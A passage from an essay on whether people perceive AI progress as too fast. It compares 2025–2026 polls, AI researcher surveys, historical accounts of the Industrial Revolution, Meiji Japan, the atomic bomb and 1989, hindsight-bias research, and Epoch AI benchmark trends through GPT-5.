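Young people might also have changed their minds between January and September. The Annenberg surveys make a general change in outlook less likely, because 53 percent of people under 30 already expected AI to harm the country in February and March, compared with 32 percent of people over 65. Young people were still the most pessimistic in October. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 65 percent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. That poll, by ABC, the Washington Post and Ipsos, covered AI's effects rather than its speed, so it can't settle the disagreement about pace.

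The gap between the parties varies just as much. Around the start of June, YouGov found 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans saying "too quickly". In September, AP-NORC found 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans saying so. Between the two polls, President Trump publicly dismissed calls for more regulation, and some Republicans may have adopted his view. But the two organisations polled different people, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll taken a week before AP-NORC's, reports that views on AI don't closely follow party or age.

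### Support for slowing down

Support for a slowdown was already high in 2023. Vox reported that in a YouGov poll that year for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72 percent of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. The poll took place long before most of the systems and incidents that people had in mind in 2026, so wanting slower progress does not depend on having seen recent advances.

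Support for slowing AI depends heavily on the alternatives offered. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a December 2025 Fox survey in which 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach that manages risks over rapid progress that keeps the country ahead of rivals such as China. The word "careful" makes that option easy to choose. *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that just under two-thirds of American adults would support an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and its question presents the pause as a step towards safety without mentioning any drawbacks.

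The CBS poll made it easier for people to express mixed feelings. Very few wanted to stop AI, and CBS's pollsters summarised the general view as a wish to slow down. Yet most respondents thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. These views are compatible if the two countries slow down together, but a government acting alone could not satisfy both wishes.

In mid-September 2026, Public First surveyed adults in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany for Politico about pausing AI development. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, respondents could choose a pause, on the grounds that AI is already good enough and pausing would reduce the risks, or choose to continue because of the significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in the United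 Kingdom, and between 30 and 40 percent in each country wanted to continue. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) adds that each national sample had more than 2,000 people, and that Americans who voted for Trump in 2024 were almost evenly split, with 44 percent for a pause and 40 percent against.

About half of people favour a pause when the question mentions the benefits of continuing, fewer than in the institute's American survey. A separate British poll in the same month gave a similar total of 55 percent. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that 37 percent of UK adults wanted to pause the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards exist and 18 percent wanted to stop developing them altogether.

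These six countries are all rich and Western, and opinion elsewhere may be quite different. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. People who like AI can still think it is moving too fast, and this result does not show whether they do.

### What "too fast" expresses

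If "too fast" simply meant "surprisingly fast", the groups most likely to say AI is moving too fast should also be the most surprised by its pace. The table below compares answers by party and age. The youngest group is roughly people under 30, and the oldest begins between 60 and 65. Quinnipiac's figures for its oldest group are for baby boomers.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Youngest | Oldest |
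|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | 70% | 60% |
| Pace is faster than expected (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 58% | 51% | 54% | 54% |
| Very concerned about AI (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 49% | 28% | 35% | 39% |
| Government has regulated AI too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 80% | 58% | 74% | 70% |
| AI will be bad for jobs (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 66% | 50% | 69% | 50% |

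The parties differ by 22 points on whether AI is moving too fast and by 22 points on whether the government has regulated it too little, but by only 7 on whether it is moving faster than expected. That 7-point gap may be due to chance, which could produce a gap of about 8 points if each party made up a third of Quinnipiac's sample. Young and old people were equally surprised, but young people were more likely to tell AP-NORC that AI was moving "too fast". They were also much more worried about jobs. In these surveys, people who say "too fast" seem to be judging AI's consequences more than its speed.

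YouGov's result is a serious exception. Its party gap on "too quickly" was only 5 points, closer to the gap in surprise than to the gap in views on regulation. Comparisons between groups are also a poor substitute for correlations between individuals' answers. Democrats might say the government regulates too little because they distrust a Republican administration, and say AI is moving too fast for an unrelated reason.

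CBS found that people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. This supports the idea that fear for jobs influences attitudes to AI generally, although a gloomy person may expect both job losses and other harm, and pessimism is not the same as thinking the pace too fast. The fear is mostly about other people's jobs. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70 percent of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30 percent of employed adults were concerned about their own job becoming obsolete.

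Many people who know a lot about AI or use it heavily also worry about it, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the worry. Half of the people who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. In Annenberg's summer survey, heavy users were far more likely than people who never used AI to expect it to be good for the country, but almost the same share of each group, 57 and 58 percent, expected it to be bad for jobs.

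Distrust is common enough to matter, but its effect on views of AI's pace is hard to separate from other influences. In the Fox poll, 63 percent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a share that has changed little since 2023. Given how many voters said AI was spreading too fast, at least 23 percent must have held both views, but that much overlap would be expected even if the two views were unrelated.

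Someone who thinks companies release new AI systems faster than legislators can write rules for them is complaining about both regulation and speed. Better rules might satisfy this person even if AI kept improving at the same rate. A pollster could test how common that view is by asking a random half of a sample to imagine that strong safeguards existed, and then asking everyone whether AI is moving too fast. If far fewer people in that half said yes, most of the complaint would be about safeguards. If both halves gave similar answers, speed itself or fear for jobs would be a better explanation.

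### What AI researchers said about acceleration

Unlike members of the public, who can only compare AI with what they expected, researchers can compare it with earlier years of their own work. In 2016 AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and asked whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of their careers. Sixty-seven percent said the second half and 10 percent said the first.

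The median career in that sample was six years, so a typical respondent was comparing about 2010–2013 with 2013–2016. The later period included the boom in deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. People who join a field because it is booming are also likely to report that it sped up after they arrived, and recent results are easier to remember than older ones.

The answers don't show that doubling times got shorter. The survey did not tell respondents whether to think in absolute amounts or percentages, and a researcher who thought in absolute amounts would say that progress had been faster in the second half even under steady exponential growth.

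In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 2,778 researchers said what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower speed than the current one, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent a faster one. These are preferences, so they don't show whether the researchers thought progress had sped up since 2016. The researchers agreed with each other much less than the American voters YouGov polled that year, nearly three-quarters of whom wanted AI to slow down.

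## What people wrote and remembered about earlier transitions

Nobody polled the British about the Industrial Revolution, so historians who want to know how fast it seemed have to rely on books, letters, diaries and memoirs. One advantage of these sources over surveys about AI is that readers know how events turned out and can compare what witnesses wrote with what economists later measured. People usually noticed a new machine or a changed town well before anyone recognised a change in the whole economy.

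### Economists who expected growth to stop

In an article for the economics site VoxEU, the historian Tony Wrigley defines the Industrial Revolution as the start of sustained growth, with output doubling at least every 50 years, or growing by at least 1.4 percent a year. The economists Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo lived through the early decades of this growth and rejected the idea that it could last.

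The classical economists reasoned that production needs land, labour and capital, and that only land cannot be increased. Land supplied food, wool, leather, timber and the charcoal for smelting metal. To produce more, people had to farm poorer land or work existing land harder, so each additional worker or pound of capital added less than the one before. Wages and profits would fall until growth stopped. Ricardo thought the laws of nature would make that condition permanent.

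The argument was sound for an economy that ran on plants and muscle. Wrigley points out that making as much iron with charcoal as Britain made in the mid-nineteenth century would have required covering the whole country in woodland. Coal removed this limit because it holds energy that plants captured over millions of years, and the steam engine turned its heat into motion. The three economists had a good reason to expect the curve to level off. They were wrong about one resource, but they were not showing exponential growth bias. Someone who now expects AI progress to stall for lack of electricity is reasoning the same way, and could be right.

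Wrigley's energy figures for England and Wales suggest why a break was hard to see. The percentages and doubling times below are calculated from them.

| Decade | Coal's share of all energy used | Doubling time of coal use over the previous half-century |
|---|---|---|
| 1650–59 | 33% | 35 years |
| 1700–09 | 50% | 45 years |
| 1750–59 | 61% | 67 years |
| 1800–09 | 79% | 33 years |
| 1850–59 | 92% | 24 years |

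Smith was born in 1723, so he grew up while coal use was rising more slowly than it had a century earlier. Coal use was rising fast by the time Ricardo died in 1823, but no economist of his day had a table like this one. Part of the late acceleration came from population growth. Wrigley finds that coal use per head rose at a very steady rate for three centuries, doubling about every fifty years.

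National income was an even weaker sign of what was coming. In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per head grew by about 0.5 percent a year between 1760 and 1800 and by 1.6 percent a year over the next three decades, enough to roughly double it in seventy years. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later cut the estimates to about 0.2 and 0.5 percent. On their figures, average income rose by only a quarter over the same seventy years. It would have risen by about 8 percent during a working life from 1760 to 1800, while a single bad harvest could change the price of bread by far more.

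*Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, a Times Higher Education review of Wrigley's essays, concludes from such estimates that Britain must have pulled ahead of its neighbours by the middle of the eighteenth century. If so, there was no explosion in output for Smith to overlook. British growth was new because it continued, and nobody could see that until the halt they expected did not come.

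*The Classical Theory of Economic Growth* argues that the three economists could hardly help being impressed by the changes of their time, and that these changes were why they studied growth. Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* with a pin factory where ten men made thousands of pins a day by dividing up the work, yet he still expected growth to end.

The term "industrial revolution" was also slow to become common. A French diplomat, Louis-Guillaume Otto, wrote in 1799 that an industrial revolution had begun in France, and Friedrich Engels used the phrase for England in 1845. According to Wrigley, the generation of Engels and Karl Marx was the first to see clearly that output was rising rapidly and would probably keep rising. The term became standard in English only after the historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures were published in 1884, about a hundred years after the events they described.

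### Mills, wages and railways

For *Liberty's Dawn* (2013), the historian Emma Griffin read more than 350 autobiographies by British workers who lived through the Industrial Revolution. She found that many men in the industrial districts remembered steadier, better-paid work and being able to find another employer if they disliked their own. Women gained much less, and many children went to work very young. The writers describe the arrival of a mill, a rise in wages or a move to a growing town. A farm labourer in a county without factories could have lived through the same decades and experienced few of these changes.

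Some trades changed very fast even though the national economy changed slowly on average. By common estimates, Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1830 and about 43,000 in 1850, a fall of roughly 8 percent a year. The number of horses in America fell at a similar rate a century later. A weaver in Lancashire would have noticed the change in his own life, but that experience would not have shown him how the country as a whole was changing.

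The railways impressed almost everyone who rode them. In *The Railway Journey* (1977), the historian Wolfgang Schivelbusch collects what early passengers wrote. The first trains ran at 20 to 30 miles an hour, about three times as fast as a stagecoach. In 1837, Victor Hugo described flowers beside the track turning into streaks of colour. In 1839, a writer in a British magazine imagined the whole country shrinking until it was not much bigger than one immense city. When lines opened from Paris to Rouen and Orléans in 1843, the poet Heinrich Heine felt as though the mountains and forests of every country were advancing on Paris.

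Railway passengers could easily notice that travel had become three times as fast because they might have made the same trip by coach a few weeks earlier. Average income growing at half a percent a year takes about 220 years to triple, so no one can compare the beginning and end of that period from memory.

Passengers' amazement at train travel wore off, even as the trains became faster. Schivelbusch describes passengers learning to look at the distant landscape instead of the blurred foreground, and then taking up reading. By 1864 the novelist Gustave Flaubert was complaining that five minutes on a train made him want to howl with boredom. Within a single lifetime, people had changed what speed they considered normal, much as the Twitter users in Moore and colleagues' study adjusted their sense of normal weather.

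### Japan after 1868

Japan's leaders set out to complete within a few decades a transition that had taken Britain generations. The last shogun's government fell in 1868. The new rulers abolished the feudal domains in 1871, opened a railway from Tokyo to Yokohama and ordered universal schooling in 1872, and adopted the Western calendar at the start of 1873.

Erwin Bälz, a German doctor, came to Tokyo in 1876 to teach medicine. That autumn he wrote that less than ten years earlier the Japanese had lived much as Europeans did in the age of chivalry, and that they now wanted to leap over five hundred years of European development at once. He feared they might break their necks. Educated Japanese told him that their country had no history worth discussing and that its history was only now beginning.

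Unlike Bälz, the writer Fukuzawa Yukichi had seen the old order himself, and in 1875 he compared living under both the old order and the new to living two lives in one body. Basil Hall Chamberlain, an English scholar who had come to Japan in 1873, said in 1890 that living through the transition "makes a man feel preternaturally old", because he could remember the Middle Ages while people around him talked of bicycles and bacilli. His remark concerns felt duration as much as speed. Seventeen eventful years seemed to him to contain several centuries, as the memory theory of duration would predict.

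These witnesses easily saw the change while it was under way. But they were describing laws, clothes, schools and machines, which changed much more dramatically than output did. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Japanese output per head grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1870 and 1913, so it did not quite double in 43 years. Someone who had only those figures would call the pace brisk. Fukuzawa's metaphor and Maddison's estimate are both fair accounts of Japan, and they differ because they describe different things.

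Japan could change quickly partly because it was copying. Its engineers could buy a locomotive whose design had taken Europeans decades to work out, and Bälz's five hundred years were how long Europe had taken to get there first. A takeoff to superintelligence would have no earlier example to copy. The Japanese case is therefore better evidence about how people respond to rapid changes in daily life than about how much anyone can speed up invention.

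### Every generation's sense of speed

German theorists have argued that the feeling of living in ever faster times is a regular part of modern life. In *Futures Past* (1979), the historian Reinhart Koselleck distinguished people's "space of experience", what they and their forebears have lived through, from their "horizon of expectation", what they think is coming. A peasant in 1500 could expect his grandchildren to live much as he did, unless the world ended first. Koselleck argued that between about 1750 and 1850, Europeans' expectations grew increasingly different from their experience. People stopped believing that they could tell from the past what to expect, and they began to describe history itself as speeding up. In 1793, for example, Robespierre told his fellow revolutionaries that it was their duty to hasten the pace of progress.

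The sociologist Hartmut Rosa distinguishes three kinds of acceleration in *Social Acceleration* (2005). Technical acceleration means that goods, people and messages move faster. The acceleration of social change means that knowledge, jobs and family arrangements go out of date sooner. The acceleration of the pace of life means that people try to do more in a day. Rosa suggests that basic social arrangements once changed over several generations, then about once a generation, and now more than once in a lifetime. In his account, complaints about speed have come in waves, with a large one around 1900, after the telephone, the bicycle and electric light.

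If Koselleck and Rosa are right, a present-day claim that change has never been so fast is weak evidence that this is true. Suppose, for illustration, that one decade in ten is exceptional, and that people call all of the exceptional decades and nine in ten of the ordinary ones unprecedented. Hearing the claim then raises the chance that the current decade is exceptional from 10 percent to 11. The claim remains weak evidence with other numbers, as long as people make it almost all the time.

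However, the recurring complaint that change has never been so fast may be correct each time. If a quantity grows exponentially, each generation sees a larger absolute increase than any before it. If doubling times are also getting shorter, each sees faster percentage growth too. Rosa thinks the acceleration is real. His argument gives no reason to dismiss people who say their times are fast, but it does mean that such reports cannot distinguish a takeoff from the usual course of modern history.

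Specific comparisons are more informative than general remarks that the world was speeding up. A traveller who wrote that a two-day journey now took nine hours gave a measurement, which is useful however often other people had made the general remark. A weaver's record of his weekly earnings over twenty years is useful for the same reason.

### August 1945

Kelly argues that people recognise a great technological shift only afterwards. The atomic bomb is the strongest historical case against this view, because the break was measurably large and the public recognised it on the day they were told.

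AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how much TNT it would take to match one kilogram of each. From gunpowder until nuclear weapons, this figure rose very slowly. Grace (2015) writes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, and that by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful.

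To express such a jump in years, AI Impacts extends the earlier trend and asks when it would have reached the new level. If r is the earlier growth rate, the jump is worth

ln(new level / old level) / r years.

AI Impacts estimates that the bomb dropped on Nagasaki represented about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Explosive power per unit of weight rose from just under 2 times that of TNT to 4,500 times. That is a little over eleven doublings, so the earlier trend must have doubled about once every 600 years. The estimate depends on which curve is extended, but it is still more than 3,000 years if AI Impacts assumes a straight line or leaves out gunpowder. The figures also understate the jump, because they use the whole weight of the bomb but only the weight of the explosive in conventional weapons.

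The historian Paul Boyer's *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) describes how Americans reacted after President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. That evening, the radio commentator H. V. Kaltenborn warned listeners that an improved version of the weapon might soon be used against them. Within days, a Milwaukee newspaper printed a map of the city with rings of destruction drawn on it. On 18 August, the editor Norman Cousins published an essay called "Modern Man Is Obsolete". Others were cheerful, and bars served atomic cocktails. Gallup found that 85 percent of Americans approved of the bombing. People disagreed about what the bomb meant, but hardly anyone saw it as an ordinary improvement in explosives.

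The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. In a speech the following February, quoted by the Modern War Institute, he said the bomb had led humanity up the last few steps to a mountain pass, and "beyond there is a different country". He had seen every intermediate stage of the work and still regarded the result as a break with the past, though his remark does not show how the bomb struck outsiders.

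The atomic bomb was an unusually obvious break from earlier weapons because President Truman announced it, it had destroyed Hiroshima, and its development had been secret. Physicists had discovered fission in December 1938, and the government had spent three years and employed more than a hundred thousand people on the project. If newspapers had reported each step, the public would have had years to get used to the idea, but the jump in explosive power would have been just as large.

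The size of the jump also depends on the measure. AI Impacts puts the cost of TNT at about $10,500 a ton in 2014 dollars. The same explosive energy cost about $16,800 from an additional early atomic bomb, or $111,000 on average when the whole programme is included. The evidence is weak, partly because the price of TNT leaves out the bomb casing, but it shows no clear gain in destruction per dollar. The death toll also had a precedent. In March 1945, nearly 300 American bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night with incendiary bombs. The atomic bomb made it possible for a single aircraft to do something similar.

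Americans therefore recognised the change at once from the power of a single bomb, but their predictions about what would follow were much less reliable. Boyer quotes predictions that atomic energy would soon run cars and make power almost free. People can recognise that a break has happened without knowing which of its consequences will arrive in ten years and which will never come.

AI Impacts attributes the bomb's jump in power per kilogram to the huge gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei. The chain reaction explains why a nuclear pile goes so quickly from inert to violently active, but it did not directly cause the jump. Better chemistry could not have closed the gap gradually. It is unknown whether AI research has a similar gap ahead of it, so the bomb proves only that such jumps can happen and that people can notice them.

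### Before and after 1989

Surveys of people who had just lived through a sudden change exist for political revolutions but not for most technologies. In April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell, the economist Timur Kuran offered an explanation in *Sparks and prairie fires* of why some revolutions take everyone by surprise. He argued that people who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, so a regime can seem unshakeable until a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger.

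Suppose, for example, that one person in a country of ten will protest whatever the others do. Two more will join once 20 percent of the country is protesting, and the others need 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. Nobody else joins, because the lone protester makes up only 10 percent. But if one of the two waiting for 20 percent becomes a little angrier and will join at 10, she joins. That brings in the other person waiting for 20, then the one waiting for 30, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Someone counting protesters would have seen one for years and then nine. Even the protesters could not have predicted the change, since none of them knew what the others were waiting for.

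The revolution of 1989 surprised most East Germans. For *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) had the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling firm, add a question to a survey of East Germans conducted from 17 February to 15 March 1990. It asked whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5 percent said yes, 18 percent said yes, but not so fast, and 76 percent said it had surprised them completely.

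The 18 percent say they expected the revolution but misjudged its pace, so their answer separates the direction of a change from its speed. Kuran considers the 76 percent all the more striking because people tend to exaggerate how much they foresaw.

Forecasts are rarer, but the German Historical Institute reproduces a series of polls on whether West Germans expected a united Germany in the foreseeable future.

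| Year | Yes, absolutely or probably | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 43% | 36% | 16% |
| 1973 | 9% | 32% | 53% |
| 1983 | 7% | 33% | 60% |
| 1989 | 23% | 44% | 33% |

Expectations of unification were already rising in 1989, which the institute attributes to the reforms in the Soviet Union and Poland. Most people still did not expect it, and it came in October 1990. The 23 percent who said yes in this poll cannot be compared with the 23 percent of East Germans who later said they had expected the revolution, fast or slow, because the figures come from different countries and concern different events.

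Journalists covering the region were slow too. In *1989*, Ascherson (2009) looks back with amazement at how long Western observers took to see what was happening, even though the communist governments were openly quarrelling and changing themselves in early 1989. Reporters had enough information, but he thinks they were following a great story in each day's events and missed the world-changing one those events added up to.

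*West Germans View Changes*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports a May 1990 poll for the magazine Stern in which 60 percent of West Germans thought unification was going too fast, 32 percent thought the pace was just right and 3 percent thought it was too slow. Fox News's poll on AI in January 2026 found almost the same split. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that people often answer "too fast" when someone else is directing a large change. Half of the West Germans in the Stern poll were also willing to make financial sacrifices for unity, so many of those who objected to the speed must have wanted unification. In another poll the same month, only 28 percent were willing to make such sacrifices, which shows how much these answers depend on who is asking and how.

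The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak found a different pattern among people who grew up in the last decades of the Soviet Union. *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005) draws on interviews and on diaries and letters from the period. Most of his subjects had never imagined that the Soviet system could end. Once it began to collapse, they quickly found that they were not surprised, and many felt they had somehow always been ready for it.

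Yurchak attributes this only partly to faulty memory. He argues that for years people had kept voting at meetings and repeating official phrases while the words lost their literal meaning. They lived interesting lives alongside these rituals, and the system seemed eternal because the rituals and phrases never changed. The conditions for its collapse were part of daily life, but nobody had a reason to see them that way. When the collapse came, people recognised its causes in things they had known all along.

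Kuran's mechanism depends on fear of punishment, so it doesn't apply to what a machine can do, which is the same whatever people dare to say about it. It could still apply to how society reacts. If people keep quiet because everyone else seems calm, as in the smoke-filled room, opinion about a technology may appear settled for years and then turn within weeks. Yurchak's finding applies more broadly. If an office kept its procedures while software quietly took over the actual work, it could seem permanent to its staff until the day it closed, and afterwards the closure would seem to need no explanation.

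### How students remembered their own predictions

The East Germans and Yurchak's subjects could not check their memories, because almost nobody had written down what they expected. In 1972, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth avoided this problem by recording Israeli students' predictions before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974). The students gave a probability from 0 to 100 percent for each of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and Soviets agreeing to a joint space programme.

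After the trip, between two weeks and several months after the students had made their predictions, the researchers unexpectedly asked 116 of them to fill in the same probabilities again. Students who could not remember an answer were to give the one they would have given at the time. After they had done this, the researchers asked them which outcomes they believed had happened.

Most students misremembered their earlier predictions as closer to what they now believed had happened. For events they thought had happened, three-quarters of those with a clear tendency remembered probabilities that were mostly too high. For events they thought had not happened, only 57 percent remembered probabilities that were mostly too low, a result that could be due to chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people pay less attention to news that something did not occur. These visits were also known for producing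 less than observers had hoped, and some students may have remembered being surprised by that.

The researchers fitted lines to the typical remembered probability y for each original probability x:

y = 54 + 0.37x for events believed to have happened,

y = 7 + 0.63x for events believed not to have happened.

When students had originally given an event a 20 percent chance and later believed it had happened, they typically remembered giving it about 61 percent, as if they had more or less expected it. When they had given an event 80 percent and later believed it had not happened, they typically remembered about 57 percent. These figures are medians across many answers, and individual students varied.

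The effect seemed to grow with time. When the second questionnaire came about two weeks after the first, 67 percent of students showed the bias for events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84 percent did, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People may therefore remember a transition less reliably in their memoirs than they did when first surveyed.

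The shift also removed surprises. Before the trips, the students' predictions were fairly accurate overall, but they missed some unlikely events. The students later believed that 10 percent of the outcomes they had given no chance had happened. Yet as they remembered their predictions, hardly anything that happened had seemed unlikely. Fischhoff and Beyth worry that this stops people from learning. Someone who gave an event a 30 percent chance but remembers giving it 50 may decide to prepare better for events that look 50 percent likely, and remain unprepared for the next one that looks 30 percent likely.

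The experiment has clear weaknesses. Only about half of the students who made predictions were in class for the second questionnaire, so the researchers had to post it to the others. The instructions also mixed remembering an answer with working out what it would have been. But later research supports the main result. A 2004 analysis of 95 studies by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues found a moderate average hindsight effect of 0.39 standard deviations, so knowing how things turned out shifts people's memories of what they expected without replacing them.

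For the 1990 survey, this means that the true share of East Germans who had been surprised was probably at least 76 percent. But people can have motives to err in the other direction. An official who failed to act before a disaster has good reason to say that nobody could have seen it coming.

### Whose accounts survive

Even accurate memories reach historians only if people wrote them down and someone kept the record. Griffin's autobiographers were literate, most were men, and they had lived long enough to look back, unlike the children who died of typhus in Manchester cellars. Many had also done well, which may have been one reason they thought their lives worth recording, so their optimism can't represent the whole working class. They also wrote about the 1790s or the 1810s decades later, when they already knew what the mills had become.

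Diaries and letters avoid some of these problems because the writers did not know the outcome. But someone still chose which of them to publish. Bälz's son selected and edited his father's papers after his father died. By then Japan was a great power, and a prophecy about a nation leaping over five centuries made better reading than routine entries. Heine was writing for a newspaper, and a mild opinion of the new railway would not have been worth quoting.

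These records cover only transitions that left people alive to describe them and institutions to preserve what they wrote. Tokyo and Hiroshima had survivors, and libraries elsewhere continued to collect their accounts. A technological change that destroyed the society it affected would leave no memoirs, so the historical record may make sudden changes seem more survivable than they are.

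## What people have said about the pace of AI since 2023

People who have commented on AI since 2023 published their views before anyone knew how the change would turn out. Researchers were testing AI systems during the same months, so a reader can compare what people said about the pace with how fast the systems were improving.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single test works for the whole period. A test hard enough for the systems of 2026 would have given those of 2023 scores near zero, and the tests that separated the 2023 systems have become too easy. Epoch AI therefore built its Capabilities Index (ECI) from nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests. The method, which Epoch AI calls a Rosetta Stone for benchmarks, assumes that

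expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half. Epoch estimates all these values together, so two models can share a scale even if they took no tests in common, as long as other models link them. It fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150.

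GPT-4 scores 125.8 on this scale. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, though it warns that its scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. The faster rise began at roughly the same time as the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Epoch AI also reports that since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year, while the best score among non-reasoning models has risen by only 6 a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5.

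Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up by fitting several curves to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and for those three, two separate straight lines fit best, ahead of a hyperbolic curve. Progress on public models seems to have sped up once, rather than doubling at ever-shorter intervals until it became too fast for observers to keep up with. In its work on the Rosetta Stone method, though, Epoch AI cautions that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break.

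The size of the 2024 acceleration in AI progress depends on the measure. Epoch AI estimates a 90 percent acceleration on its own index, but only 40 percent on METR's time horizons, where it began six months later. Epoch's index also has no natural unit. *General capability* compares it to IQ, where equal steps may not be equal gains in ability.

### Twelve small steps to GPT-5

Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the best score rose by 24.2 points in 12 record-setting steps, an average of about 2 points every two and a half months. Someone who tried only GPT-4 and GPT-5 would have seen the whole rise at once. Someone who tried every third record-setting model would have seen four steps of about 6 points each, and an enthusiast who tried them all would have found GPT-5 only about 2 points better than the model before it.

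A step of 2 points is hard to detect even with dozens of benchmarks. Epoch gives OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, a score of 142.7 (90 percent confidence interval 140.9 to 143.7). The next record-holder in its table, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3), so the two intervals overlap. The first record-holder with an interval entirely above o1's is o3, from April 2025. A person who tests a new model with a few favourite questions has much less evidence, and could reasonably conclude after each release that little had changed.

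This helps to explain why GPT-5 disappointed so many people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, called it overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and others took it as a sign that progress was running out. Epoch's own analysis that month found that GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4 about as much on benchmarks as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, but OpenAI had released few stronger models between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and many between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The disappointment was a poor guide to later progress, as the best score kept rising at about the same rate for another year.

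Release frequency can't be the whole explanation, because most people had not been following the records. Altman wrote that week that before the launch, fewer than 1 percent of free ChatGPT users used a reasoning model on a given day. Those who hadn't used one should have noticed the biggest improvement. But GPT-5 automatically chose whether to answer quickly or reason first, and soon after the launch only 7 percent of free users were getting its reasoning on a given day. The component that made this choice also failed on the first day, which made GPT-5 seem less intelligent than it was.

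Some of the anger was about OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, an older model whose friendly manner many people liked, and not about progress. OpenAI restored access for paying customers within days. Someone who missed GPT-4o might have called the new model a step backwards even if it had scored 20 points higher.

### Why it can feel normal

In a November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, the AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said it was crazy "how normal the slow takeoff feels". He would have expected investing 1 percent of national output in AI to feel like a bigger deal. Sutskever replied that people get used to things fast and that the investment was abstract, since most people only saw news of a company announcing a sum of money.

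These are separate explanations. If people get used to AI, as Twitter users did to unusual weather, they should be impressed when they first use a new system and less so later. If the change is abstract, they were never impressed and are calm only because it has not reached them. The explanations also lead to different forecasts. Patel thought life would keep seeming much the same to the average person even into the singularity. Sutskever disagreed because he expected AI to spread through the economy and people to feel its effects very strongly.

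A month later, Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) gave another reason. It cited a report that OpenAI was finding its model improvements hardly mattered to the average ChatGPT user, who might ask which film to watch or who the oldest president was. Older models already answered such questions well, so users couldn't see the improvement in a better one. Meanwhile, the highest time horizon METR had measured rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes within a year. The gains were clearest in coding agents, which most journalists and policymakers never used.

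Altman's remark that progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind would apply to everyone equally. But if these explanations are right, the same year will feel different to a programmer than to someone looking for a film. The alarm of early 2026 fits that prediction, since it came largely from people who write software.

### Alarm in 2026

In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay, *Something Big Is Happening*, that tens of millions of people saw. He compared the moment with February 2020, when a few people were worried about a virus and most others thought they were overreacting. He wrote that AI could now do the technical part of his job without him, and that workers in other fields would soon have the same experience.

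The comparison holds in that exponential growth can go unnoticed, but the speeds differ. At the American rate of March 2020, ten doublings of coronavirus cases would take a month, while ten doublings of METR's time horizon would take about three and a half years at its rate since 2023. A doubling of cases also meant twice as many infected people, whereas an AI system that can handle tasks twice as long may replace no workers or a whole department.

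Marcus replied that Shumer had offered no data for his claim that AI could build complicated software without errors. He also objected to Shumer's use of METR's time horizons, since they are based mostly on software tasks and on a 50% success rate. These are fair criticisms of a forecast for all office work, but they don't show that Shumer was wrong about his own job, which he could judge better than Marcus could.

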